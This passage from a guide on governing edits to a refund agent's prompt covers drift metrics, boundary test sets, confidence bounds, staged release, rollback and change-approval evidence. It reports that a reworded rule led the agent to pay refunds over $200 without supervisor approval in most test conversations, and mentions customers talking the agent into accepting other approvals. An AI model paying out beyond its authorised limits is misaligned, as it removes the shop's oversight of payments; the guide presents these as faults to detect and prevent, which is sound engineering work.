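The two versions produce different outcomes for 18 requests:

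18 ÷ 400 = 4.5%

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 400) ≈ 2 percentage points

In similar traffic, the two versions would therefore probably differ on 2.5% to 6.5% of requests. But some of those differences would have appeared without any edit. When the team runs the old version a second time, 8 outcomes, or 2%, differ from its first run.

Real agents vary at least this much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores varied even in the runs at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found similar variation in models that grade answers. At temperature zero, the verdicts of two small, older models flipped in 2.8% and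 7.9% of repeated trials.

Subtracting 8 from 18 suggests that the edit changed about ten outcomes. That estimate is very rough because both counts are uncertain. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points, so the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 20. The subtraction also doesn't show which requests the edit affected. If the agent decides some requests at random with even odds, two runs will disagree on about half of them. Eight disagreements would then imply about 16 such requests in the set, and another pair of runs would probably disagree on a different eight.

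To find the affected requests, the team runs each of the 18 ten more times under each version. In 11 of them, the agent's decisions vary about equally under both versions. In the other seven, the agent almost always asks a supervisor under the old version and usually pays under the new one. All seven are for amounts between $205 and $290.

Only 20 of the 400 requests were for more than $200, so the edit has changed at least 7 of the 20 cases the rule covers. The overall figure of 4.5% doesn't show this. The team also reruns the other 13, because an affected request can give the same outcome twice by chance.

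### A formula for behavioural drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, define behavioural drift between one version of a system and the next as:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's real traffic, gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for it, and Pr denotes probability. In the example, the estimate of D is 0.045.

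A value above zero identifies requests that someone should inspect. Abbas and colleagues point out that it isn't a failure in itself, since an update may change outcomes for the better. They also warn that the formula doesn't detect changes within one type of outcome. If the agent used to ask a supervisor for approval and now asks the customer, both count as "asked for approval", so D doesn't change. The shop therefore has to record whom the agent asked.

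The formula also assumes that each version always chooses the same outcome for a given request. A real agent's choice can vary between runs, so the shop should report the 0.045 together with the 0.02 from running the old version twice. The estimate also depends on the mix of cases. If the team added hundreds of refunds near $200, D would rise even though the agent was no worse, so the team keeps those cases in a separate set.

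### Refunds just over the limit

The shop needs that separate set because randomly chosen requests are seldom close to a limit. Suppose only three of the 400 requests are for amounts between $190 and $210. If the agent started getting all three wrong, the overall rate would change by only 0.75 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error.

The team writes 300 conversations about refunds between $200.01 and $300, varying the customer, the product and the argument. It writes another 100 about refunds of $150 to $200, to check that the agent doesn't start sending small refunds to supervisors. One of these is about a refund of exactly $200, which the old rule allows without approval. With the new wording, the agent pays without asking a supervisor in 171 of the 300 conversations, so the team rejects the edit.

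The employee's idea can still work if the prompt defines its terms. The revised text reads, "Large refunds require approval. A large refund is one over $200, and approval means a supervisor's approval." This is longer than the original rule, but the other four rules can now use the term, and the number appears only once.

### Cases that did not prompt the edit

The team can't test the revised text only on the conversations that exposed the fault, because it wrote the definition to fix them. A record of real edits shows how much this can matter. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, describe a Chinese delivery company that uses written rules to approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. A program applied the rules, so a model's randomness can't explain any change in the results. Staff edited the rules daily over 22 days, and the researchers compared an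 earlier version with the final one:

| Cases | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 recent cases that informed some of the edits | 75.1% | 76.8% | 1.7 points |
| 1,462 earlier cases that no edit had targeted | 77.0% | 77.3% | 0.3 points |

The gains were about 15 extra correct decisions in the first set and 4 in the second. Zha and colleagues advise relying on the second figure, and someone who saw only the first would greatly overestimate the benefit. But the second figure may be too low, because those cases are older, and a rule for a new kind of appeal can't improve decisions on cases from before that kind appeared. Cases from the following week would have been a better test because they would have been recent and unseen.

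Approving every appeal would have been correct in 76.6% of the second set, almost as often as the final rules were. Overall accuracy can look good when one answer is nearly always right, so the shop should report results for refunds over $200 separately.

The company also tried replacing 62 rules with a decision tree of four, which an experienced employee wrote without testing it against the existing rules. On 40 cases that nobody had used to write either version, five models averaged 67.5% correct with the short version and 75.1% with the long one. The set is small, but the loss is consistent with the result on a larger one.

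A test can also be too strict for the number of cases it uses. In an automated version of the procedure, Zha and colleagues discarded any round of edits that lowered accuracy by more than two points on a batch of 15 cases. Each case was worth 6.7 points, so one chance error could block a good edit. Rules produced with this safeguard were no better than rules produced without it at choosing between approval and rejection, and were about four to five points worse at assigning a category.

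### What no failures in 300 trials means

The team writes 300 new conversations about refunds just over $200 and runs the revised text on each of them once. The agent asks a supervisor every time. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the agent failed in 1% of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent trials would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

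A rate of 1% is therefore just about compatible with the result, and anything much higher is unlikely. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains a shortcut that medical researchers use for this. If a side effect doesn't occur in any of n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. For the shop, 3 ÷ 300 is 1%, which could mean one large refund a week without approval. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 trials without a failure.

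The trials also have to be independent and resemble real requests. Running one conversation 300 times would show only how the agent handles that conversation. The 300 conversations here are all different, but the same few people wrote them and may all have overlooked a trick that a customer will try.

The shop can guard against that with less work by having the payment software block any refund over $200 that lacks a supervisor's approval. Abbas and colleagues recommend this kind of separation for agents that take actions, with one part of the system writing to the customer and another authorising the payment. The rule also stays in the prompt so that the agent doesn't promise refunds the software will block.

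### Authorisation and staged release

The refunds manager authorises the edit together with an engineer who didn't write it. They see the old and new texts, the rejected version, the test results, and the remaining uncertainty of up to 1%. Their record includes the model, harness release and reasoning effort used as the baseline in the tests. They also decide what happens to conversations already under way. Here, those conversations can finish under the old text because both versions are meant to have the same effect. Before the release, the shop tells supervisors and complaints staff about the change.

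Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a staged release of this kind in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*. When Anthropic updated its research agent, it ran the old and new versions together and gradually moved traffic to the new one, so that agents in the middle of a task could finish.

The shop has to choose its stages with large refunds in mind. If the new version handled 5% of requests, it would receive about 100 a week, but only five of those would be for more than $200, so it would handle only ten large refunds in two weeks. A fault affecting one large refund in ten would have a 35% chance of affecting none of them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The shop therefore starts at 20% of requests, moves to 50% after a week, and moves to all requests a week later. It can go this fast because the payment software stops any large refund that lacks approval.

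### Monitoring, rollback and closure

During the release, the shop counts how often the payment software blocks a large refund and how often the agent sends a refund of $200 or less to a supervisor. It compares both counts with those from the weeks before.

The authorisation lists the conditions for rollback. If the software blocks even one large refund because the agent skipped the supervisor, or if a customer talks the agent into accepting some other approval in place of the supervisor's, the person on duty restores the old version without asking anyone. A single event might come from a rare fault that the old version shared, but restoring the old text causes the shop little trouble. The person restores the old wording of all five rules, restarts the running conversations and checks that the old text has loaded. Staff then use the version number stored with each refund to find the affected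 customers, since restoring the rules doesn't reverse payments already made.

The shop investigates a blocked refund even though it does no damage. OSHA's standard likewise requires an investigation of events that "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release, as well as events that did.

The shop closes the change after three weeks at full traffic, when the new version has handled more than 300 large refunds. By then staff have updated the handbook and the backup model's prompt and corrected any old copies of the rule in the agent's notes. They have also added the seven affected requests and the difficult conversations to the regression set. Staff record the reason for the definition in the version history.

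### A separate check for each kind of drift

After closure, the rule can still go wrong in four ways, and a check for one will usually miss the others.

| Kind of drift | What the shop compares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A fingerprint of the stored prompt with that of the approved one | Every time the agent starts |
| Loading | The full text sent to the model with the approved text, for the main and backup models | At every release, and daily on a sample of live conversations, including long ones |
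| Factual | The rule with the finance department's current limit and the list of people who can approve | When either changes, and every quarter |
| Behavioural | Outcomes on the 400 past requests and the conversations near $200 with the outcomes recorded at approval | Every week, and after any change to the model, harness or prompt |

The new rule makes the loading check more important. If the definition is at the end of the prompt and a size limit cuts it off, the agent will receive only "Large refunds require approval", which is the version the team rejected. The stored file will still match its fingerprint, so a fingerprint check won't catch the problem.

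A program can't do the factual check alone, because someone has to know that finance has raised the limit to $250 or that a supervisor has left. AWS suggests keeping a list of which agents depend on which business processes, so that the people responsible for an agent get an alert when one of its processes changes. It gives a quarterly review as an example. OSHA's yearly certification would be too slow for a limit that finance can change in an afternoon.

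*AgentAssay* (2026) illustrates behavioural drift with a hypothetical support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice. A regression test on Wednesday would have caught the drop. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests after any change to the model, the prompt or the main documents. The shop also runs its tests weekly, because a provider may not announce a change.

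The shop needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If chance alone changes 2% of outcomes, about 8 of the 400 will differ in a typical week, and 15 or more will differ in about 1.7% of weeks. An alarm set at 15 would go off by chance about once a year. Before setting the threshold, the team should run the approved version several more times, since a single comparison gives only a rough estimate of the 2%. For the conversations near $200, one failure is enough to prompt an investigation.

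Each week's outcomes have to be compared with those at approval. RADE's formula compares each version with the one before it, so ten updates that each changed 1% of outcomes would all look harmless. Together, they could change nearly 10%.

### Whether approval slows work and invites bypass

The full procedure takes days, even for an edit to one sentence. AWS warns that if the process is too burdensome, teams bypass it for urgent changes and create an informal process that leaves no record.

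The best-known evidence on change approval comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. According to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), respondents whose significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed. Respondents with a clear process for approving changes were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

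The figures are weaker evidence than they sound. DORA found its almost 1,000 respondents through email lists, social media and respondents' own contacts. Only 12% of teams were low performers, so the 2.6 is probably based on little more than 100 answers. Everyone answered at one point in time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. DORA says organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so the poor performance may come before the approvals.

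The definition of performance also matters. DORA grouped respondents by how often they release changes, how long a change takes, how quickly they recover from a failure, and how many changes fail. The first two measure speed, so a slow approval process would count against an organisation on both, even if it prevented every serious failure.

The finding about failed changes is more relevant because it doesn't depend on speed. However, a survey that finds no evidence of a benefit doesn't show that there is none. The report also says that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which would mean fewer failures, but the next paragraph suggests that this was a slip.

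Even taken at face value, the research is evidence against approval by people distant from the work, not against review. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review every change, with automated tests to catch faults early and extra scrutiny for risky changes. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because that leaves reviewers less attention for the changes that need it. The shop's major route mostly fits this advice. The refunds manager is outside the engineering team, but DORA accepts that some decisions with business risk need higher-level approval. An engineer also may not know why a supervisor has to approve a refund.

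Separate routes also save a lot of staff time. Suppose the shop makes 40 edits a month, five of them major. If a major review takes six hours and a minor one takes 15 minutes, the monthly total is about 39 hours, compared with 240 if every edit took the major route.

The weak point is classification, because people can save time by calling a major edit minor or by splitting it into several small ones. OSHA requires a compliance audit at least every three years by someone who knows the process. The shop should audit far more often, for example by picking ten minor edits each quarter and running them through the tests for major edits.

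The shop should also track how long edits wait for a decision and how many use the emergency route. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too. The shop can't fully do that because its major tests take days. But if emergency edits become common, it should first look for delays in the normal routes.
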